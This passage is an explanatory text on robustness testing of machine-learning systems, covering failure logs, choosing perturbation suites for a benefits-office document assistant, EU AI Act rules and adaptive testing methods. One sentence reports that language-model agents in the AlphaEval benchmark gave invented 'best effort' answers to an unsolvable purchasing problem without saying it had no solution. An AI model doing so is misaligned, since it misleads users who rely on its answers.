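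We can therefore infer little about the risk of using FSD in glare from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. Those figures would help calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for FSD in glare, because they aren't broken down by weather or light.

Many failures also go unrecorded. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), a car sends Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its data link. The worst crashes could therefore be among the least likely to appear in Tesla's figures.

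The crash count depends on which crashes are considered relevant. The agency's letter covers any crash in which FSD was on during the 15 seconds before impact, while Senator Markey's office refers to Tesla's use of a five-second window. If a driver blinded by glare takes control ten seconds before impact, the crash counts only under the 15-second window.

Outsiders often have little information about failures in deployment. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

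Failures of language-model agents may go unreported because users who don't check the answers don't notice them. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on production tasks, most responses to a purchasing problem with no solution gave an invented "best effort" instead of pointing out that the problem couldn't be solved.

Finally, several causes often act together. In the Thai clinics, poor light, hurried nurses and a strict quality threshold all contributed to the rejections. In the Tesla crashes, the drivers may not have realized that the system had lost visibility, or that they had to step in. According to Tesla's analysis, its later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Classifying all nine only as glare failures would leave out these other possible causes.

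### Estimating what the log hasn't shown yet

Despite these limits, a failure log can give an estimate of how many of the coming failures will be of a new type. The method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two numbers. If the log has $N$ failures, and $n_1$ types appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next failure is of a new type})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

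Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 200 failures, and 18 types of failure appear in it just once. The estimate is $18/200=9\%$.

This works because a failure whose type appears only once in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. That is true of 18 of the 200 failures, so if the next failure is like a random one from the log, it should have about a 9% chance of being a new type.

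The algebra gives the same answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a failure is of type $k$. A given failure is the only one of its type if it is of type $k$ and the other $N-1$ are not, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{n_1}{N}\Big]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}.$$

The right-hand side is exactly the probability, after $N-1$ failures, that the next failure is of a new type. After $N$ failures the probability is slightly lower, but for $N = 200$ the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points.

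Chance matters more. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{n_1+2n_2}/N$, where $n_2$ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. If the robot's log has ten such types, the standard error is $\sqrt{38}/200$, or about 3.1 percentage points, and the 95% range is about 3 to 15%.

We can also use the estimate to approximate $w_0 r_0$, the part of the overall error in use, $R$, that comes from unlisted disturbances. If we treat the types in the log as the list, this part is about $R\,n_1/N$. If the robot fails on 2% of its deliveries, new types of failure should affect about $0.09\times2\%=0.18\%$ of all deliveries. The firm has to count its successful deliveries too, in order to calculate $R$.

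The 9% describes only failures, because a new disturbance that the robot handles well never enters the log. The estimate also doesn't show what the new failures will be or how much harm they will do, which could range from a late parcel to a collision with a cyclist.

The estimate also depends on conditions staying the same. If the firm collected its log between April and September, the estimate applies to similar months, not to the first winter with salt on the roads. A software update or a new group of customers can change the mix of failures too.

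The failures should also be independent. If a single server outage adds 100 failures of a type already in the log, the estimate falls from 18/200 to 18/300, or 6%, although the firm has learned nothing about other types. It would be better to count the outage as one event. If people are less likely to recognize and record an unfamiliar failure than a familiar one, the estimate will be too low when applied to all failures.

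The result depends heavily on how finely people sort failures into types. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which describes a system that searches for agent failures in generated test environments, sorted the same 961 failures in two ways. The first used eight fixed categories, and the largest, incomplete work, held 264 failures. The second grouped failures by more specific descriptions and split those 264 among 163 groups.

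Treating the 264 failures as a log shows how much the sorting matters, although they came from a deliberate search and aren't a random sample of failures. If we count them all as one type, the estimate is zero. If we sort them into 163 groups, at least 62 groups must contain a single failure, because otherwise the total would exceed 264. The estimate is then at least 62/264, or 23%.

Either way of sorting can be right, depending on what the firm wants to know. If it wants to know whether it will need a new kind of repair, it could sort failures by the repair they require. It should choose the sorting rule before counting and apply it to the whole log, because splitting only the recent failures more finely would make new types seem to appear faster than they do.

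## How to choose a fixed set of perturbations

A failure log is a good source of ideas for a perturbation suite, but a new system doesn't have one yet, so its testers have to work out in advance what might go wrong. The procedure below has seven steps, and the evidence for some of them is better than for others. It produces a fixed suite, so every model gets the same test. (Testers can also let earlier results guide later tests, but then different models get different tests.)

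Suppose an assistant reads documents for a benefits office. Claimants photograph their payslips with a phone and send them with a short message. The assistant finds the monthly pay, looks up the employer in a register and enters both in a form.

### List the possible disturbances

The office can start by following the information from the payslip to the form and noting what could disturb it at each stage.

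| Stage | Possible disturbances |
|---|---|
| Document | Coffee stain, crease, stamp over the text |
| Light | Shadow, glare, dim light |
| Camera | Focus blur, motion blur, tilt, finger over the lens, sensor noise |
| Sending | Compression, low resolution |
| User | Photograph upside down, typing errors in the message, unusual wording |
| Tools | Register doesn't reply, form rejects an entry |

People easily overlook disturbances they have never encountered, so a more systematic method helps. Safety engineers have long used one called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which became common in the chemical industry. They divide a system into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". They then ask what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

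Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They divided the path of the information into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light travels through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Pairing the 52 properties of these parts with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. For example, "no" combined with an object's texture suggests a plain white wall, on which a program that compares two camera views can't find matching points. Several experts worked through the combinations separately and then compared their answers. This took a year and produced a public checklist of 947 entries.

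Other testers can reuse the checklist by writing down what their system is for and where it will work, then crossing out whatever doesn't apply. Zendel and colleagues tried this for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 entries relevant, rejected 552 and couldn't judge the other 106 from images alone. They then searched three standard stereo datasets for the 289 hazards and found 34, 57 and 76 of them. Even if no hazard appeared in more than one dataset, 122 would still be missing from all three. Many of the missing hazards involved several light sources, the medium or the sensor.

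The listed hazards make the task harder. Six stereo algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas with hazards as in the images as a whole. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up with nine algorithms, also found that images with hazards tended to be more difficult. Neither result shows that the list is complete, and Zendel and colleagues planned to extend it with lessons from systems in use.

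The checklist covers only vision, but the office can apply the guide words to the rest of its system. Applying "no" to the register's reply gives a timeout, and applying "other than" gives the record of a different company with a similar name. For the delivery robot, applying "less" to the lens's transparency would probably have led someone to think of dirt, ice or salt.

It's better to list the hazards first and then look for software that can imitate them. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) started with 50 ready-made image transformations and used the checklist to filter them. They kept the 45 that matched a hazard, then the 31 of those whose strength could vary continuously, and finally one for each of eight hazards. This is convenient, but it leaves out any hazard that no existing program can imitate. The office should keep such hazards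 on its list and report them as untested.

### Remove types that test the same thing

Five of the office's 18 disturbances (two kinds of blur, sensor noise, compression and low resolution) damage fine detail. If models that handle one of them usually handle the others, testing all five adds little information and gives this kind of damage too much weight in the average.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this redundancy by training three copies of the same network. One copy trains on clean images only, another also on images with corruption 1, and the third also on images with corruption 2. Let $R^{m}_{c}$ be the relative accuracy of model $m$, which is its accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. The *overlapping score* is

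$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{2}}{R^{m_2}_{2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{1}}{R^{m_1}_{1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{1}}\right)\right\},$$

where $m_1$ trained on corruption 1, $m_2$ on corruption 2 and "clean" on neither. Each fraction compares the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested corruption itself. The score is 1 if the two corruptions are the same, and 0 if, on average, training on one doesn't help with the other.

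Suppose the clean-trained network has a relative accuracy of 0.50 under corruption 1 and 0.60 under corruption 2. Each specially trained network reaches 0.90 on its own corruption. The network trained on corruption 1 gets 0.75 on corruption 2, and the one trained on corruption 2 gets 0.60 on corruption 1. Then

$$O_{1,2}=\frac12\left(\frac{0.75-0.60}{0.90-0.60}+\frac{0.60-0.50}{0.90-0.50}\right)=\frac12\,(0.50+0.25)=0.375.$$

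Training on corruption 1 gives half of the possible gain on corruption 2, but training on corruption 2 gives only a quarter of the possible gain on corruption 1. Averaging the two fractions hides this difference, so both should be checked before dropping a corruption type.

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped strongly, so robustness to damaged texture counts more towards the ImageNet-C result than robustness to other changes, such as brightness. Four training methods that do well on ImageNet-C lowered the corruption error (AlexNet = 100) by 10 to 22 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven types.

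They also found two simple corruptions that didn't overlap with any of the 15. One covers the edges of the picture with a uniform shade, and the other covers a square somewhere in it. Three of the four methods made the network worse at both. With DeepAugment, the corruption error for the covered square rose from 63 to 72. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a network handles stains on a payslip or salt on a lens, both of which can hide part of the picture.

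Calculating the scores for two network architectures required 30 trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. The two architectures gave very similar results, so testers who can't retrain their own model can probably use a small open one instead. They could also compare the errors of many existing models or, as Mintun and colleagues did, measure how similarly two corruptions change a network's features.

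### Cover many groups evenly

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a perturbation type to a suite only if it doesn't overlap with any type already there. Their later results suggest this rule is too strict. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), they calculated overlapping scores for 40 candidate corruptions and used a clustering program to sort them into six groups. Five of the groups can be described as spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and color distortions, while the sixth is a mixture.

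To check the groups, they measured how much accuracy 21 image classifiers lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same group and 0.10 when they were in different groups.

They then drew 1,000 random suites for each of several designs and calculated how strongly the classifiers' average loss on a suite correlated with their loss on natural shifts. The natural shifts were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. The table gives the mean correlation over the five shifts. ImageNet-P, in the last row, measures how often a model changes its answer across a sequence of slightly altered pictures.

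| Suite | Groups | Types per group | Total types | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| Random | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| Random | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| Random | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| Random | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| Random | 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | | | 15 | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P | | | | 0.650 |

For a fixed number of types, covering more groups helps. Six types from six groups do slightly better than the 15 types in ImageNet-C. Adding types also helps if each group has the same number, but the gains shrink. Going from one type per group to two adds 0.024, and adding a third adds 0.008.

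Balance between groups matters too, though small imbalances do little harm. Laugros and colleagues started with suites that had two types from each group, then swapped types to make the groups unequal. One swap lowered the mean correlation only from 0.740 to 0.738. The mean correlation fell to 0.680 in the most unequal suites, which had seven types from one group and one from each of the others. Suites with just one type from each group had a mean correlation of 0.716, so adding six more types from one group made the test less predictive.

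The balanced suites of 18 do better than ImageNet-C on three of the five natural shifts (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the sketches) and slightly worse on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, their correlation is 0.785, compared with 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P, and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

The correlations are also uncertain. If the 21 models were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.75 would be about 0.47 to 0.89, but eight of them are versions of ResNet-50, so the interval is probably wider. Laugros and colleagues also did not adjust the robustness gap for clean accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues did. Laugros and colleagues say that the models' clean accuracy is comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network pretrained on far more data. The order of the designs is more convincing than the exact correlations, because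 it was the same on all five natural shifts when suites of equal size differed only in how many groups they covered.

The office could sort its 18 disturbances into six groups: fine detail, light, shape (tilt, crease and upside down), covering (stain, stamp and finger), the wording of the message, and tools. Taking two from each group gives 12 types.

### Set severities by what people can still do

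A perturbation shouldn't change the correct answer, and a practical way to check this is to test whether people can still do the task. Hu and colleagues build on this idea by requiring that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's.

Researchers showed pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each picture contained a car. For each of eight perturbation types, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture.

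The same setting can affect two pictures very differently, since more brightness may improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visible change in each picture instead of relying on the program's settings. Their measure is

$$\Delta_v = 1-\mathrm{VIF},$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information a person could still get from the altered picture. They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. After sorting the pictures by $\Delta_v$, they looked for the point at which human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. The table gives this limit for the four types they tested on both ImageNet and the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

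| Perturbation type | Limit on ImageNet | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerated less change in the tiny images, so a limit measured on one kind of image doesn't apply to another. The limit also varies by perturbation type. On ImageNet, it was 0.98 for defocus blur but only 0.48 for random color changes. Using the same amount of visible change for both would make the blur test too easy or the color test unfair.

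Hu and colleagues' rule for passing is too strict, however, because a model passes only if we can be 95% confident that it loses no accuracy at all. A model that truly lost nothing would fail 95% of the time, since it could pass only if by luck it did clearly better on the noisy pictures. Under Gaussian noise within the human limit, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognizing cars fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper confidence limit on the loss is therefore $0.45+1.645\times0.61\approx1.45$ points, so ResNet-50 fails. A more sensible rule would allow a small loss, such as 2 points, and ResNet-50 would then pass.

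The office should run its own small experiment, because reading a number takes more detail than noticing a car. Clerks could read altered payslips as they normally do, with their usual amount of time. If they begin to misread the pay at a certain level of blur, the office can set its three severities at and below that level.

The set should also include some photographs that nobody can read, where the right response is to ask for a new one. The Thai clinics and the Tesla crashes showed that systems can fail by rejecting too many pictures or by carrying on when visibility is too poor. For tool errors, severity could be the number of consecutive times the register doesn't respond.

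### Include some combinations

Most suites apply one disturbance at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easy to identify. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, also test one fault at a time and leave combined faults for later work. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, is for programs that predict quantities such as air pollution or a wind turbine's output from past sensor readings. But real disturbances often occur together. A phone in dim light, for example, uses a longer exposure and amplifies the signal, so the photograph is blurry and noisy as well as dark.

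Testing every combination of perturbations is impossible, a problem that *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) calls combinatorial explosion. The office's 12 types at three severities make 36 single settings, but there are $66\times9=594$ ways to pair two different types.

Software testers often reduce the number of tests by making sure that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. Three disturbances that can each be present or absent have eight combinations, but four versions of a payslip cover every pair:

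| Version | Dim light | Tilt | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

With ten disturbances, six of the 1,024 possible combinations are enough to cover every pair. But five of those six would contain six disturbances each on average, and hardly anyone could read them. So this method works best for a few disturbances at a time, preferably ones with a common cause. Clerks should check the combined pictures too, since a picture that is readable with either of two disturbances may not be readable with both.

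The program should apply the disturbances in the order they happen. The stain comes first, then the light, the blur, the sensor noise and the compression. If the program added noise before blur, the blur would smooth away much of the noise.

The office can check whether a combination of perturbations does extra harm by comparing its result with the result expected from the single tests. If the assistant keeps 90% of its clean accuracy in dim light and 80% with a tilted page, and the two effects are independent, it should keep about 72% with both. If it keeps only 50%, the combination is worth reporting separately.

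### Keep some dissimilar types secret

The office should hold back some types of perturbation until the final test and, as Mintun and colleagues recommend, choose ones unlike those the developers know.

Windmann and colleagues provide seven kinds of fault for training and eight different but related kinds for scoring. Training on the first set made the programs less sensitive to the scored faults in all three runs on traffic data, but on air pollution and wind power data it helped in some runs and did harm in others. Scoring the programs on the training faults would probably have shown a more consistent benefit. However, the scored faults are also public, so the separation depends on developers following the rules.

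The simplest way to get dissimilar types is to hold back a whole group, drawn by lot before anyone has seen any results. If the office draws the covering group, the developers get ten types from the other five groups, while stains, stamps and fingers over the lens stay secret. Drawing by lot keeps the office from picking a group it expects to be easy or hard. It also makes the secret group a fair sample of the six on the list, but one group isn't enough to measure how much results vary between groups, and the draw provides no evidence about hazards that aren't on the list.

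Secret types also have to be replaced over time. Once the developers learn that stains cause failures and change the model in response, stains become a development type, and the next version needs a new secret group.

### Report each type, the mean and the worst

Which model ranks first can depend on the choice of summary figure. The made-up results below show the percentage of payslips that each of three assistants reads correctly. The gap is clean accuracy minus the mean of the four perturbed results.

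| Assistant | Clean | Blur | Glare | Tilt | Stain | Mean of four | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 92 | 90 | 92 | 50 | 81 | 50 | 15 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 78 | 80 | 74 | 78 | 74 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 8 |

A has the best mean, B has the highest worst result, and C has the smallest gap but reads fewer payslips correctly than B in every column. The choice between A and B depends on how common stains are. A is 24 points worse than B on stains and 12 points better on average on the other three types, so B is more accurate overall if more than a third of the disturbed photographs have stains. The office needs the result for each type to work this out.

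With real systems, too, the program that ranks first can depend on the measure. When Windmann and colleagues tested forecasts for an electricity transformer, a different program did best on each of three measures: error on clean data, relative increase in error under the program's worst fault, and error under that fault. On traffic data, the program with the lowest clean error had the second-largest relative increase in error under faults. The researchers report all three figures because none can replace the others.

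The worst result is partly a matter of chance. If several types are about equally hard, the one with the unluckiest sample of payslips comes last and looks worse than it is. Retesting that type with new payslips gives a fairer figure.

The office should also count wrong answers and requests for a new photograph separately. A wrong entry could cost somebody part of their benefits, while a new photograph usually takes a minute. An assistant that reads 74% of stained payslips correctly and asks for a new photograph of the rest is much safer than one that reads 80% correctly and misreads the rest.

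### What the law and technical standards ask for

If the office uses the assistant to help decide who receives benefits, the EU's AI Act will probably class it as a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, according to the copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Article 15 doesn't specify perturbation types, severities or pass marks. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

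The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The EU adopted it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline from October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Benefits decisions are among the Annex III uses.

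One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows a *harmonised standard*, which is one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. The others were still in development, so the office can't yet rely on one for robustness.

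International standards don't settle which perturbations to test either. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report that gives an overview of neural network robustness but doesn't specify which perturbations to use. The report describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests could show. It divides assessment methods into statistical comparisons with undisturbed data, mathematical proofs, and experiments or expert judgment. Part 2 of the series covers mathematical proofs, and a planned third part should cover worst-case perturbations and distribution shift.

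Tamponi and colleagues argue that a robustness claim means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of worst-case attack, and the other used X-rays from the United States to test a tuberculosis classifier trained in China. Both are robustness tests, but we couldn't predict from either result how the classifier would have done on the other test.

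They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a public collection of recommended tests that developers can add to. The collection would save the benefits office a lot of work, since other offices presumably get the same creased and badly lit payslips. But developers could train on any public list of tests, as they could with ImageNet-C, so an assessor would still need some perturbation types that the developers haven't seen.

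## How to let earlier results choose the next test

A fixed suite runs as many tests on a perturbation type the model always handles as on one it often fails on. In *adaptive testing*, the tester uses the results so far to choose the next test. This needs only black-box access, because the tester just has to record which tests failed.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the failure most likely to happen in use, and estimating how often failures will happen. A method that is good at finding failures can be poor at estimating how often they happen.

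### Choosing among perturbation types

Suppose the benefits office can run only a few more tests of its assistant with blur, glare and stains. If it tests only the type that has caused the most failures so far, an unlucky first batch could lead it to choose the wrong one. If it tests all three equally, it wastes tests on types the assistant handles well. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each type is a machine and each misread payslip is a payout.

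A common solution is the *upper confidence bound* rule. In each round, the office tests the type with the highest score,

$$\text{score}_k=\hat r_k+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the share of failures under type $k$ so far, $n$ is the number of rounds so far and $n_k$ is the number of those rounds that tested type $k$. The second term is a bonus for types with few tests, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

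Let each round use ten new payslips, with $\alpha=0.3$. The office first tests each type once, and the assistant misreads 1 payslip with blur, 4 with glare and 3 with stains. The score for glare is then $0.4+0.3\sqrt{\ln 3}\approx0.71$. The next five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Blur score | Glare score | Stain score | Type tested | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.61 | Glare | 2 of 10 |
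| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Stain | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.72 | Stain | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Stain | 3 of 10 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Glare | 3 of 10 |

Glare looked worst at first, but a second batch showed that it wasn't. The score for blur rises from 0.41 to 0.52 without any new tests, so the office will eventually test blur again.

### Harmful noise in training

Guo and colleagues use this rule to train their robot model. At each step, it selects one type of noise to add to the model's input. Instead of a failure rate, they use the amount by which the noise raises the training loss on the same example. A tester with black-box access can't see this loss and would have to count failures. (Their formula favors the most harmful noise, but their pseudocode has a minus sign that would favor the least harmful.)

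Average success across the 17 perturbation types was 76.6% with the rule and 69.3% without it. The five types that disturb the robot's movements averaged 53.3% either way, which makes sense because the rule selects only input noise. The largest gain was on shifted images, from 62.3% to 92.7%. A simpler version that trained on randomly chosen input noise averaged 61.8%, below the original model's 62.6%, but it also wasn't trained against noise in the movements.

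Choosing the most harmful type of perturbation makes sense in training because the model changes. Once it has learned to handle shifted images, they do less harm and the rule picks another type. A model under test stays the same, so the rule keeps picking the worst type, even when another misread stain would teach the office little. Even in training, the most harmful examples aren't always the most useful. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead favors the kinds of failure that most improve a language model when it is retrained on them.

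A tester who wants coverage could set a minimum number of tests for every type, or count only new kinds of failure. Under the second rule, a misplaced decimal point at the office would count once, however many payslips it affects.

### Serious failures on a small budget

Some failures also matter more than others. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) choose which tasks to test an airline booking agent on, and the same method would work for choosing perturbation types. Each task has a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that can't be undone.

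Their main method is a version of *Thompson sampling*. For each task, it keeps a probability distribution over possible failure rates, draws one rate at random from it and multiplies that rate by the task's impact score. It then runs the task with the highest product. For tasks with few trials or none, it also uses features such as whether the task involves a payment.

In a replay of 824 recorded trials of GPT-4o on 70 tasks, the method found failures with a total impact of 215 on a budget of 50 trials, compared with 62 when every task got an equal share. The highest possible total for that budget was 250. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the task with the highest impact times observed failure rate, reached 205, so most of the gain comes from using impact and earlier failures at all. The relative advantage over equal shares shrinks as the budget grows, with totals of 1,054 for the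 method and 858 for equal shares at 700 trials.

However, the total counts repeated failures of the same task. The reported costs imply that about 44 of the 50 adaptive trials failed, and since tasks had up to 17 recorded trials each, a few tasks could account for all of those failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures don't necessarily mean more varied ones. They also warn that a task with few trials is "unexamined" rather than safe.

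### Searching over continuous settings

Many perturbation types have settings that vary continuously, so there is no short list to choose from. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) present a method for this case in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* and use it to test a neural network that finds runways in pictures from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the test pictures from two settings, the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and a test failed if the network missed the runway.

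After each round of tests, the method fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that is quick to run and predicts the chance of failure at untested settings. This one is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results and is less certain far from the tested points. The method then chooses three new settings:

- one where the surrogate is very uncertain
- one near the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure
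- one drawn at random from the region where it predicts failure, with settings that are common in use drawn more often

To find the boundary, the method looks for large values of $\hat f(1-\hat f)$, where $\hat f$ is the predicted chance of failure. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and only 0.09 when it is 10%. The first two choices favor settings that are common in use, but this preference fades over time.

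The runway detector failed 571 of 999 tests, or 57.2%. To estimate its failure rate in use, Moss and colleagues laid a grid of 250,000 settings over the whole range and calculated

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where $p(x_i)$ is how likely setting $x_i$ is in use, and $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure there and 0 otherwise. The estimate was 0.58%, about a hundredth of the failure rate in the tests. If they had drawn 999 settings at random according to $p$, they would have expected only about six failures. At that rate, it would take about 17,000 random tests to get a standard error of a tenth of the estimate.

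The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so we can't tell how accurate the estimate is. Moss and colleagues measured how many tests their method saved on three toy problems with known answers. It needed fewer than 1,000 tests on each, and closer to 100 on two of them. On one of those two, ordinary random sampling gave no usable estimate with about 250,000 tests.

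Some of this saving comes from the surrogate and some from the adaptive choice of tests. When Moss and colleagues fitted the same surrogate to 999 tests chosen without looking at earlier results, the error on one toy problem was 26 to 58% of the true failure rate, compared with 0.7% for adaptive tests. On another problem, an evenly spaced grid did almost as well as adaptive testing, with an error of 0.3% compared with 0.1%.

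They also tried each way of choosing tests by itself, with 90 tests on a problem that has two separate regions of failure:

| How the tests were chosen | Tests that failed (%) | Error in the estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain settings | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 41.1 | 93.7 |
| Predicted failures | 70.7 | 21.7 |
| All three | 29.8 | 3.6 |

Testing only where failures were predicted found the most failures, but its estimate was off by 22%. Testing uncertain settings found very few failures, but its estimate was nearly as good as the full method's. A search without exploration can settle on one region of failure and miss the others. Duan, Che and Yang (2026) similarly warn in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* that searching in a single direction tends to keep exposing similar failures.

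Moss and colleagues stress that the 0.58% also depends heavily on $p$. They assumed that approach angles are normally distributed around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and suggest learning the distribution from flight records instead. The office would also need to know how blurry its claimants' photographs are. A surrogate like this suits a search over a handful of settings, but searching over thousands of individual pixels needs other methods.

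### Searching for small colored spots

A robot that refurbishes laptops has to find the screws before it can remove them. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tested three screw detectors by adding a faint, soft-edged colored spot to each picture. Seven numbers describe a spot: two for its position, one each for its size and softness, and three for its color.

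Their search is a genetic algorithm that keeps 40 spots and makes new ones by combining and altering them, repeating this for 500 generations. It favors spots that make the detector less confident or less accurate about where the screws are, and that change the picture little. Random search got the same number of tries, 20,000 per picture in each run.

| Detector's training pictures | Guided search: failures (%) | Random search: failures (%) |
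|---|---|---|
| Black screws | 26.3 | 9.9 |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| Screws in more varied settings | 10.4 | 1.5 |

Guided search was clearly better at finding failures, and the spots that caused them changed the picture less. But the percentages count only the spots kept at the end of each run, not all 20,000 tries. The search also keeps some spots that change the picture very little, even if they do no harm. The 26.3% is therefore useful for comparing the two searches, but it doesn't estimate how often the detector would fail in real use.

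### Correcting the failure rate

The same problem arises with the office's three types. After eight rounds, the assistant had misread 25 of 80 payslips, or 31%. But half of the 80 had stains, because the rule kept choosing that type. Suppose that in use, 60% of the photographs with one of these disturbances have blur, 30% glare and 10% stains.

*Importance weighting* corrects for the difference. Each result gets the weight $p/q$, where $p$ is the type's share in use and $q$ is its share of the tests:

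| Type | Share in use (%) | Share of tests (%) | Weight | Misread | Weight × misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 60 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Glare | 30 | 37.5 | 0.8 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Stain | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 15, so the estimated failure rate in use is $15/80\approx19\%$ rather than 31%.

This estimate is shaky because it relies on only ten payslips with blur. Misreading one more of them would raise it by 6 percentage points. To estimate the failure rate in use as precisely as possible, the office should test each type in proportion to $w_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$, where $w_k$ is its share in use and $r_k$ its failure rate. With these rates, about 49% of the tests should go to blur, 38% to glare and 13% to stains, which is nearly the reverse of the split the rule produced.

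The correction is right on average only if the tester draws tests at random with known probabilities and every possible failure has some chance of being drawn. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, explain the second condition and warn that the variance of such estimates grows roughly exponentially with the number of settings.

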